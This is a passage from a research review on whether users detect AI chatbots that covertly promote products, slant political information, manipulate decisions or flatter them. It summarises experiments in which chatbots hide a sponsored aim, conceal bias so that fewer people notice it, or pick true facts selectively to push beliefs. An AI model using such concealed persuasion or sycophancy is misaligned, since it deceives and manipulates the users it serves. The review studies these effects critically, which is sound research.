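Instructing the chatbot to conceal the promotion reduced reports of bias from 22.3 to 14.6 per cent, but also made the chatbot much less persuasive. Compared with the placement group, the share of customers choosing a sponsored book was 34 percentage points higher in the persuasion group but only 14 points higher in the concealed group.

The concealed version comes close to the design that Shanks and colleagues recommend, in which people report bias equally often with the slanted chatbot and the comparison one. Reports of bias were 4 percentage points more common with the concealed version than with chat placement, a gap that could be due to chance, while choices moved by 14 points. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap in reports runs from about −2 to 10 points, so as many as one extra customer in ten might have noticed something.

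We can infer that the ordinary persuasive chatbot swayed some customers who did not report bias, without identifying which ones. To produce a difference of 34 points, it must have changed the choices of at least 34 in every 100 customers, but only 22 in every 100 reported bias. Even if it swayed all 22, at least 12 in every 100 were swayed and did not report bias.

The same reasoning can't be used to show that the concealed chatbot swayed customers without their reporting bias, because it may have swayed as few as 14 in every 100, and about 15 reported bias. Everyone it swayed could have reported bias, but that is unlikely. If being swayed was unrelated to reporting bias, the concealed chatbot swayed about 12 customers in every 100 who didn't report bias, and the blatant one about 27. Making the promotion less noticeable therefore probably reduced unreported influence, because most people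 had failed to report even the blatant kind.

A seller interested only in sales would have done better without concealment. A company that feared complaints or an investigation might accept fewer sales in return for fewer suspicious customers, but it is not clear that this trade would be worthwhile. Compared with chat placement, the blatant chatbot produced about three extra choices of sponsored books for each extra report of bias. The concealed one produced about three and a half, though that figure is highly uncertain.

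The chatbots' wording helps to explain why the discreet version was less persuasive. It treated sponsored and other books more alike, and measured differences in wording accounted for more than 90 per cent of the gap in persuasiveness between the two versions. The uneven treatment that made the chatbot persuasive also seems to have made it noticeable. If that holds elsewhere, a chatbot cannot push very hard without leaving some trace in the text. An auditor comparing hundreds of conversations might find that trace even though a customer reading one would not.

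That limit may be less firm than it looks, because the models were following a written instruction and had no training for the task. The shop also chose its sponsored books at random, so the chatbot often had to promote a book that suited the customer no better than the alternatives. As Salvi and colleagues point out, a real advertiser could match products to people, and recommending a product that already suits the customer might take less persuasion.

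### Labels and second thoughts

Customers who saw the warning and the labels still chose a sponsored book 55.5 per cent of the time, 5.7 percentage points less often than those who saw neither. Salvi and colleagues had predicted a fall, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the labels may have done nothing, or they may have removed nearly half of the effect. The comparison also spans two experiments, because the researchers ran the labels and concealed versions in February 2026, about two weeks after finishing the other three. Random assignment within each experiment doesn't guarantee that the January and February customers were alike.

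Salvi and colleagues then tested how firmly people stood by their choices. Each customer could keep the chosen book or take a dollar instead. In a debriefing afterwards, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let everyone decide again. This resembles the easy approximation to Tarsney's test, which is to check whether people would still endorse a choice once they were better informed.

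Before the debriefing, between 30 and 39 per cent of customers in each group kept their book, with no significant differences between groups. The debriefing reduced this share by about 5 points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot. The fall was 3.2 points with chat placement, and 1.2 points with search, which could be chance. Most people had already taken the dollar, so a fall of 5 points is a larger proportion of those who had kept their book. In the persuasion group, 26 of the about 152 people who had kept their book, roughly one in six, gave it up after the debriefing, and five others switched from the dollar to the book.

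Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot created genuine conviction, because people it had persuaded were as willing to keep their books as anyone else. This test is not very demanding, because a customer who wished she had chosen another novel might still prefer the one she had to a dollar, and the debriefing did not offer her a different book. The figures also include customers who resisted the promotion and chose an unsponsored book. These customers had less reason to reconsider, so the fall may have been steeper among people who chose a sponsored book.

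Surprisingly, the debriefing had the same effect on customers who had already seen the labels. They knew which books the shop was promoting, so learning the names of those books cannot explain why they changed their minds. The debriefing also described the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, and Salvi and colleagues think customers found this more informative than the labels. It may have made them see the chatbot's enthusiasm as a technique used on them. Or the word "manipulation" may simply have made them like the book less.

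### Political bias that half the users recognised

People may find a slant easier to recognise in politics, where they know roughly what each side tends to argue. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. Each talked to GPT-3.5, an older and much weaker model than those in the bookshop experiment. The researchers had instructed it to respond as a radical left-wing Democrat, a radical right-wing Republican or a neutral citizen, without revealing its leaning.

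In one task, participants imagined they were mayors dividing spare money between public safety, veterans, schools and welfare. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and submitted a final version. The budgets moved towards the model's politics even when those politics conflicted with the participant's own. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut the share for schools by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5.

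In the other task, participants used the model to learn about obscure policies, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The results were less uniform. The conservative model reduced both parties' support for policies that liberals tend to favour. The liberal model did not raise support for those policies any more than the neutral model did, apparently because the neutral model also raised it.

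One Republican's conversation with the conservative model shows what the bias could look like. The participant was learning about multifamily zoning, which allows buildings with several homes, and agreed with it at first. The model answered each question without obvious propaganda, often acknowledging the advantages of such housing, and then added opponents' concerns, such as traffic and crowding. The participant thanked the model for raising points they hadn't considered, and ended up strongly disagreeing with the policy.

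At the end, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the model had seemed biased in any way. Of those who had talked to a biased model, 54 per cent said it probably or definitely was. The figures in the appendix imply that 17 of the 111 people with the neutral model (15 per cent) said the same. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1, more than twice the value for the persuasive chatbot in the bookshop. If one chatbot in ten had a bias like this, about 28 per cent of reports of bias would be correct.

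Besides the subject, the designs of the studies may help explain the difference. Fisher and colleagues compared the biased models with one meant to be neutral, whereas the bookshop's comparison chatbot was also promoting books. Their participants had several conversations with the same kind of model before answering. Telling the models to respond as a radical may also have produced cruder arguments than a company or campaign would want.

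Participants would have had trouble detecting bias from a model's persuasive techniques. Fisher and colleagues had another model classify the techniques in the budget conversations and found no significant difference between the biased and neutral versions, which all appealed to values and authority. But the conservative model wrote more about safety and security, and the liberal one more about fairness and the economy. To notice that difference, a participant would have to think about what the model had left out.

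### Whether recognising the bias helped

Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between the answers of people who recognised the bias and those of people who did not. They conclude that the models influenced both groups similarly. If so, recognising the bias did not protect people, although much law and advice is based on the hope that it does.

The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. They also acknowledge that they did not randomly assign who noticed the bias, so people who noticed it may have differed from the rest, such as in how much they knew about politics.

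The calculation could also miss an effect of recognising the bias, because it scored movement towards conservative positions as positive and movement towards liberal positions as negative, then added a single term for recognition across both models. Suppose that recognition halved everyone's movement from 2 points to 1. Scores would drop from 2 to 1 with a conservative model and rise from −2 to −1 with a liberal one. The average effect of recognition would then be zero, even though it had halved each model's influence. A better analysis would have estimated the effect separately for each model.

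The policies that liberals favour are a partial exception. On these, only the conservative model moved people differently from the neutral one, so the effects of the two biased models would cancel out less. Recognising the bias still made no significant difference (p = 0.36 for Democrats and 0.96 for Republicans). This is weak evidence that recognition didn't help much, because the comparison included few people.

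The same problem affects a more hopeful result in the paper, that people who said they knew more than most about AI were slightly less susceptible. This result rests mainly on Democrats discussing policies that conservatives favour. In that group, those who said they knew more about AI gave more liberal answers after allowing for which model they had used. This could mean that they resisted the conservative model or went along more readily with the liberal one.

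### Suspicions that people volunteered

Asking people whether a chatbot was biased may put the idea into their heads. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead looked for suspicions in people's general comments. They gave 233 participants imaginary decisions that were either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as handling a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For example, one tracker looked cheap but required a subscription whose cost would eventually exceed the user's budget.

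Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again. One group talked to a neutral version of GPT-4o. A second group talked to a version with a hidden objective to promote one of the harmful options. A third group's chatbot had the same objective and a list of established manipulation tactics.

Sabour and colleagues counted a harmful shift when someone's favourite changed from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. In financial decisions, this happened in about 60 per cent of cases with each of the two manipulative chatbots. For the neutral chatbot, the paper's results section gives 28 per cent and its abstract gives 36, both much lower than 60. In emotional decisions, the rates were about 42 per cent with each manipulative chatbot and 13 per cent with the neutral one.

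At the end, participants described their overall impression of the chatbot, and the researchers marked any comment suggesting that it had an ulterior motive.

| Chatbot | Suspicious comments, financial | Suspicious comments, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden objective | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 28.9% | 9.7% |

These percentages are a minimum, because people can be suspicious without writing it down. But very few people who used a neutral chatbot volunteered a suspicion. In the bookshop experiment, where the researchers asked directly, about 11 per cent of the placement group reported bias. Unprompted suspicions may therefore be rarer than prompted ones but more likely to be correct. The groups, of about 39 people each, are too small to be confident about this. Even with no suspicious comments in the neutral financial group, the true rate could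 be as high as about 7 per cent. A false-alarm rate of exactly zero also makes d′ infinite, which reflects the small size of the group more than people's ability to detect a hidden aim.

The list of tactics did not increase harmful shifts, but in financial decisions it was associated with twice as many suspicious comments. The difference is only about six people, so it may be chance. If it is real, the tactics made the chatbot easier to notice without making it more effective, which suggests that noticeability and influence don't always change together. They did in the bookshop, where the instruction that made the chatbot harder to notice also made it much less persuasive.

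Fewer people volunteered suspicions about emotional advice, and the differences between the three chatbots there were not significant. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the influence was more covert in this setting. It was also weaker, and people may be less likely to suspect a motive when nobody is obviously selling anything. It is harder to see what anyone would gain by encouraging a user to avoid a friend than by recommending an expensive tracker.

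Sabour and colleagues' second kind of evidence is that most people found the manipulative chatbots helpful. In financial decisions, 87 per cent said so when the chatbot had only a hidden objective, 79 per cent when it also had tactics, and 97.5 per cent when it was neutral. The researchers treat these rates as comparable and infer that people were largely unaware of the manipulation. But the gap between 79 and 97.5 per cent is not small, and a person can find a chatbot helpful while suspecting that it favours one option.

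The participants were also playing an imaginary user, whose needs and budget Sabour and colleagues had written, and they lost nothing by choosing badly. People spending their own money might have been more suspicious of the chatbot's advice, or they might have trusted it more because they would not have known they were in an experiment.

### Moral judgements, and a question nobody asked

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest of these experiments and makes the boldest claim about awareness. It states that participants "remained unaware of the persuasive intent" of a chatbot that changed their moral judgements, but it describes no question that asked them about this.

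The researchers recruited 53 participants at the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate how immoral eight actions were, on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. After four of the ratings, participants spent five minutes discussing the action with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their minds. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. After the other four, they chatted about something unrelated to morality, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

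When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, although these figures come from only 26 people. Ratings hardly changed after chats about topics such as pets.

Part of this movement could be regression to the mean, because the chatbot always argued for a rating closer to the middle of the scale. The average for the comparison chats would not show this, because high and low ratings would move in opposite directions and cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. Even so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden aim, because nobody in the experiment had five minutes of honest discussion about the manager, which might also have changed people's views.

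After each conversation, participants rated how much they liked the chatbot and how convincing they found it. These ratings are the only evidence about awareness. Neither differed significantly between the persuasive and comparison chats (p = 0.12 and 0.43), and Teng and colleagues infer that people didn't notice the persuasion. But people can like a chatbot and find it convincing while knowing that it is trying to persuade them. With only 53 participants, the lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the ratings were the same.

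It is also unclear what it means to find a chatbot convincing when the subject is whether one prefers cats. Participants almost certainly noticed that only some conversations concerned the action they had just rated. At least after the first round or two, they knew that they would rate it again, so some may well have guessed what the chatbot was for. Others may have thought it was just offering another point of view. An open question at the end about the purpose of the study would have given at least a rough idea of how many participants held each view.

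## Why biased suggestions and flattery are judged balanced

Users often have to rely mostly on the kind of general impressions that Teng and colleagues measured. They can't see the instruction behind a reply, so they have to judge it by other cues, such as whether it sounds competent, flatters them or agrees with them. These cues help only if they are stronger when the system influences people more.

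### Suggestions that finish a sentence

Users have little reason to suspect autocomplete, because it only offers to finish what they are already writing. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested biased autocomplete in two experiments with 2,582 participants.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others had an assistant, based on GPT-3.5, that was instructed to favour testing. It offered phrases of about 24 words, which writers could accept by pressing the tab key. A third group had no assistant but first read a fixed list of the AI's arguments. Everyone then gave their opinion on testing, with unrelated questions mixed in to disguise the study's purpose.

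People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the assistant's influence didn't come only from the information it supplied. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words. These people chose not to accept the suggestions, so the comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups. But if people mainly rejected suggestions they disagreed with, this self-selection would make the shift look smaller than it was.

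In the second experiment, 1,097 people stated their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned left or right depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone typed "In my view" about the death penalty, and the assistant continued that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its position, while those who wrote unaided did not move.

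About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. The "reasonable and balanced" question is a poor test of whether people noticed the slant, because a one-sided suggestion can still be reasonable. The remaining quarter did not necessarily notice it either, since some may have had no opinion. The comparison group had no assistant to rate, so we can't tell how often people would call an unbiased assistant's suggestions unbalanced.

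The researchers expected a warning to help. In the second experiment, they told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. The wording may be partly why, since Science News compares the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A modest benefit may also have gone undetected, because the experiment divided its participants among at least four groups, which left fewer people in each. Warnings did help in some other trials, including *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* and *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*.

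Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations for the shift. People may adjust their stated attitudes to fit what they have written, they may infer their views from their own essay, or the assistant's arguments may be fresher in their minds. The experiments can't distinguish between these. In the first two, the influence passes through the user's own writing, so she could examine every suggestion, correctly judge it reasonable, and still miss what changed her mind. This may also be why the debriefing failed, since a writer who learns that the assistant was biased still doesn't know which of her own sentences she would not have written without it.

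Feeling in control can be misleading for the same reason. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found in *Reactive Writers* that people writing with AI tend to start by evaluating its suggestions. They didn't notice the AI's influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the text, but deleting a suggestion doesn't restore what the writer would have thought without it.

### A slant is easier to see from the other side

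An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers shows how much a writer's own opinion can affect whether she notices a slant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans replied to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others used an assistant based on GPT-3 that had a hidden instruction to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Afterwards, 45 per cent of people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote unaided. Both assistants shifted beliefs by about 0.2 standard deviations.

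The researchers then compared people whose assistant shared their opinion with people whose assistant opposed it.

| Answer about the assistant | It shared the writer's opinion | It opposed the writer's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| It inspired or changed my thinking and argument | 34% | about 20% |

Both groups had assistants with the same kind of instruction, yet people were three times as likely to report an imbalance when they disagreed with it. The formula for d′ puts this gap on the same scale as the gaps between steered and unsteered conversations:

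z(0.30) − z(0.10) = −0.52 + 1.28 = 0.76.

In the bookshop, the corresponding figure for the persuasive chatbot and the one that only placed sponsored books first was 0.48. The comparison is rough because the questions and settings differ, but it suggests that whether users report bias can depend as much on their opinions as on what the system did.

People who agreed with the assistant, however, were more likely to say it had influenced them. They had accepted more of its suggestions, so they could see its contribution to their text. Their answer may have been correct, but the question covered both being inspired and being changed, so someone could say yes just because the assistant helped her put an existing opinion into words.

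Jakesch and colleagues asked about people's earlier opinions only after the writing task, to avoid committing them to a view. Some people whom the assistant persuaded may therefore have remembered agreeing with it all along, like the students in the busing discussion, and been counted as people who already shared its opinion. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because the assistants moved these recalled opinions by just 0.14 SD.

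Even among people who disagreed with the assistant, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable. Some had grounds for this, because the assistant supported the intended side in 86 per cent of the whole sentences it wrote but only 62 per cent of those it completed after the writer had begun them. Someone who kept starting sentences against the assistant's position would have seen a less consistent slant.

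### Flattery about politics

If people notice a slant mainly when they disagree with it, they should be especially bad at noticing sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 3,285 participants.

The first study, described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), had 1,083 participants. Some discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o instructed to validate their views. Others talked to a version that challenged their views, or to one with no special instructions. A comparison group chatted about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their attitude to gun control, and how certain they were of it, before and after the conversation.

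*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the flattering chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the comparison group, while the disagreeing one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The flattering chatbot also increased certainty by 4.04 points. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. A second experiment, with 1,019 people, extended the design to GPT-5 and to the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare.

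Across the experiments, participants saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. In the gun-control discussion, the two chatbots moved people by similar amounts in opposite directions, so these judgements did not reflect how much each one influenced them. The flattering chatbot was designed to be biased, but people were more likely to miss its bias because it favoured them.

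A person who supports gun control presumably thinks the evidence supports it too, so a chatbot that agrees with her will seem accurate even if she isn't vain. Suppose people judge bias by the distance between a chatbot's position and their own, and a woman's support for a policy is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. A neutral chatbot at 50 is 20 points away from her, while a chatbot at 80 that promotes the policy is only 10 points away, so she would think the neutral one more biased.

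If people judge bias by how far a chatbot's position is from their own, successful persuasion would also make the chatbot look less biased. Suppose a man starts at 40 on an opinion scale and the chatbot is at 80, 40 points away. If it moves him to 55, the distance shrinks to 25, although the chatbot's position hasn't changed. The people whom a chatbot influences most could therefore be among the least likely to report bias.

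In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues had 1,183 participants talk to sycophantic chatbots that either gave facts supporting the user's opinion or only validated it. The one-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. A user who watches only for compliments could therefore miss the selective facts that have more effect on her attitudes.

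### Advice about a quarrel

People may react differently when they ask for advice about their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than other people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people more convinced they were right and less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. Participants also trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

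In one experiment from Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other group did, and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends. They also trusted their version 8 or 9 per cent more, depending on the kind of trust, and rated its responses 9 per cent higher in quality.

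When asked for their impressions, people described the flattering model as "objective" and "fair", and praised its "honest assessment". People described the other model in similar terms about as often. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Stanford (2026) that users know models flatter them, but don't know that flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

This result fits poorly with the theory that people call a system biased when it disagrees with them. The second model had instructions to condemn the user's behaviour, so if disagreement were enough to make a model look biased, people should have called it objective much less often. Perhaps people seeking an outside opinion on a quarrel expect that it may go against them, whereas people discussing gun control already know the opposing arguments. Alternatively, counting words in people's comments may be too crude to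 detect a difference that a rating scale would reveal. Disagreement did reduce trust and perceived quality, so people may have disliked the critical answers without thinking them biased.

The 1.04-point belief shift is the difference between people whom one model vindicated and people whom another was instructed to condemn, so some of it may come from the condemnation. Rathje and colleagues can separate the effects of flattery and disagreement because their comparison group talked about pets.

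Some cues affected what people thought of the AI without affecting its influence. In the preprint's other experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's response written in either a friendly or a machine-like style. The style affected how much they trusted the AI morally and wanted to use it again, but not how right they thought they were. An exploratory analysis found that the flattering responses mentioned the other person and that person's perspective less often. This omission may be why those responses made people less willing to make amends, and it is much harder to notice than a friendly tone.

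People sometimes recognise flattery. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment by Sun and Wang in which people discussed self-driving cars with chatbots. Participants could often sense that a chatbot was trying too hard when it both changed its opinion to match theirs and complimented them. When a chatbot changes its position during a conversation, users can see evidence that they would not have if it had agreed from the start.

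The user's opinion doesn't always affect perceived bias either. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, people's views on an issue strongly predicted whether they still believed misinformation after an automated fact checker had corrected it. But their ratings of the system's bias and reliability depended on how much they trusted AI in general, and weren't significantly linked to their views on the issue. People can evidently reject what a system tells them without calling it biased. Disagreement seems to be one of several cues people use to judge bias, and it may matter more in a political argument than in a factual correction or a request for personal advice.

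Researchers can also test the link between impressions and influence by changing the impression directly. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Compared with no banner, the warning lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11 SD. People's belief that they were in the right was 0.08 SD lower with the banner, which was not a statistically significant difference. The title presents these as different results, but the two figures are close, and the confidence interval for the second runs from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03. The experiment shows that a label can make people slightly more sceptical of a chatbot, but it does not establish that the label failed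 to reduce the chatbot's influence on their belief that they were in the right.

### Good advice seems more influential

People may also judge how much a system influenced them by how good its advice was. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were travelling from left to right. Each person worked with three algorithms in turn, for 30 rounds per algorithm. One was always correct. Another overstated the percentage by about 25 points on average. The third was just as inaccurate, but its errors had no consistent direction.

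In each round, people saw the algorithm's estimate only after they had given their own and decided how much weight the algorithm should have in a joint answer. They therefore couldn't copy it, and any change in their own estimates had to come from earlier rounds.

With the biased algorithm, people overestimated the movement to the right by 2.7 points on average, up from 0.6 at the start. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Glickman and Sharot compared the increase in bias with the improvement in accuracy on a common scale and found almost no difference (−0.01 SD, confidence interval −0.19 to 0.17). But participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them considerably more than the biased one (by 0.57 SD).

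This comparison treats a certain amount of added bias as equal to a certain amount of added accuracy. The researchers tried two conversions and got the same result with both, but "equal influence" is still less definite here than it would be if both algorithms had pushed people in the same direction. Participants may also have understood "influence" as how much they chose to rely on each algorithm. If they gave the accurate one more weight in the joint answers, they could reasonably say it had influenced them more.

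Still, their answers were a poor guide to the drift in their own estimates. A drift of two points is hard to notice when a typical error is about 15 points. People who could tell an algorithm was unreliable may also have assumed they had ignored it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people infer what influenced them. If so, people can easily overlook the influence of bad advice because they don't expect to follow it.

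Expectations about AI can affect people before they have judged any particular advice. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, people decided whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, saw another answer, and could change their own. Their beliefs about the source of the other answer made more difference than its actual source. When the two answers differed and people believed the other one came from an AI, they changed theirs 33 per cent of the time if it did and 32 per cent if it really came from a person. When they believed it came from a person, they changed theirs 17 per cent of the time if it really came from an AI and 11 per cent if it came from a person.

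### An ideal reasoner and a flattering chatbot

If people misread these cues, better reasoning might seem to be the remedy. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this idea with a mathematical model. Their simulated user follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out thinking both equally likely. In the model, the truth is that they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

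1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70 per cent chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot finds two facts, such as news headlines. Each has a 60 per cent chance of suggesting that vaccines are safe and a 40 per cent chance of suggesting that they are dangerous.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. If the reply is impartial, it picks at random. If the reply is sycophantic, it picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes something up if necessary.
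4. The user updates her belief.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all, and simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level. They counted how often the simulated user became at least 99 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous.

The researchers first modelled a user who assumes that every reply is impartial. Each fact that suggests danger multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each fact that suggests safety divides them by 1.5. To be 99 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she needs odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130, the facts suggesting danger must outnumber the others by 12. This very rarely happens with an impartial chatbot. It happens in half of the conversations with a chatbot that always flatters her, because the flattery reinforces whichever opinion gets ahead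 early. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the user reached this false certainty significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose that every reply is sycophantic but the chatbot must choose between the two facts it has found. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it can support her unless both facts suggest safety, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the time. She therefore sees a fact suggesting danger 64 per cent of the time, although only 40 per cent of the facts do so. If she says that vaccines are safe, she sees one only when both facts suggest danger, which happens 16 per cent of the time. If *q* is her current confidence that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that the next fact will suggest danger is

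0.64*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*) = 0.16 + 0.48*q*.

This is more than half once *q* exceeds about 0.71. If the misleading facts happen to outnumber the others by three, her confidence reaches 77 per cent. From then on, the chatbot's true statements are more likely to push her towards the false belief than back towards the truth. Checking each statement would not help her, because they are all true.

Chandra and colleagues then simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and how it would then choose its replies, but not how often it is sycophantic. She estimates this from the conversation while also working out whether vaccines are safe. She became falsely certain much less often than the uninformed user, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 per cent of the replies were sycophantic. Above that level the risk declined,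 because the user can tell that a chatbot is sycophantic when it nearly always agrees with her.

When the chatbot could use only true facts, the informed user was at higher risk whenever at least 20 per cent of its replies were sycophantic. She was more vulnerable to this chatbot than to one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selecting facts is harder to detect statistically than inventing them. Preventing a chatbot from making false statements can therefore make its flattery harder for an alert user to detect, even though it protects a less alert user.

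The informed user's risk is small in absolute terms. If a claim is false and she interprets the evidence correctly, at most about 1 in 99 conversations can produce evidence strong enough to turn even odds into 99 to 1 in favour of the claim. This limit applies to the average over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, so the risk at a particular level may be higher. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a slight increase in risk could harm many people if a billion people use chatbots.

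The model shows that flattery can make users certain of something false even when they reason without mistakes. It can't show how often this happens to real people, who can talk to friends, read something else or end the conversation. Chandra and colleagues describe the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but a stubborn person who ignored the chatbot would resist completely despite reasoning worse.

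The informed user also concludes that she can learn little about the world from a chatbot that keeps supporting whatever she says. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, tended to see an agreeable chatbot as unbiased. Even people who recognise flattery don't always discount it. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some users became more sceptical after noticing it, while others accepted it, including one who described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

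## Whether people recognise dark patterns in interfaces and chats

Dark patterns in websites and apps usually rely on a particular button, box or message to push users towards a choice. This is why the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act can list designs to ban. It also means researchers can show everyone the same screen, ask what they noticed and mark the answers. When a chatbot flatters users or presents facts selectively, it is often hard to say exactly what they should have noticed.

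### Tricks that stay on the screen

Some dark patterns are much easier to notice than others. Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, tested several taken from real services. Few people would overlook the one in a clothing advert, where the button for declining read "No thanks, I like wearing lame clothes". A subtler example was a settings page that explained how face recognition protects people and what they lose by keeping it off, but left out the risks of turning it on. One participant thought the page was just explaining the benefits and possible drawbacks. A slanted chatbot does something similar when it misleads by omission, since every sentence it writes may be true.

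Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues (2020), in *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them*, recorded ten minutes' use of each of 240 popular Android apps and found dark patterns in 95 per cent of them, with an average of 7.4 per app. Two researchers went through all the recordings together because they had found that even specialists overlook dark patterns.

The researchers then showed 589 people three 30-second videos of apps in use. The first two apps each contained a dark pattern, and the third, a Lego game, had none. After each video, participants said whether they had spotted any malicious design, meaning design that tries to trick or manipulate users. For the apps with a dark pattern, 25 per cent of answers were yes, 20 per cent were unsure and 55 per cent were no. For the Lego game, 5 per cent of people said yes.

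Treating the two yes rates as detections and false alarms gives a d′ of about 0.96, twice the figure for the persuasive chatbot in the bookshop. The comparison is rough, partly because the Lego game always came last, after people had answered the question twice.

People who answered yes also didn't always mean the intended dark pattern. At the end, the researchers showed people the actual dark patterns and asked those who had answered yes or unsure whether this was what they had meant. The paper's text reports that 24 per cent said it was, but its counts (229 of 527) give 43 per cent. On those counts, people found the intended pattern in about a fifth of viewings, though some may have overstated in hindsight what they had noticed.

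Far fewer people mentioned dark patterns unprompted. When Di Geronimo and colleagues invited comments on the apps before asking about malicious designs, only 7 per cent of the 366 people who commented mentioned anything like a dark pattern. Participants were also more alert during the second video, once they knew what the researchers would ask.

The pattern people missed most often was an online shop adding insurance to the order by default, which could have cost them money. Only 14 per cent reported a malicious design there, compared with 26 to 30 per cent for the other four apps. Some people who reported no malicious design had probably seen the pattern but thought it normal. One wrote that having to watch an advert to carry on playing a game is so common that people no longer think about it.

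### Recognising a pattern and feeling able to resist it

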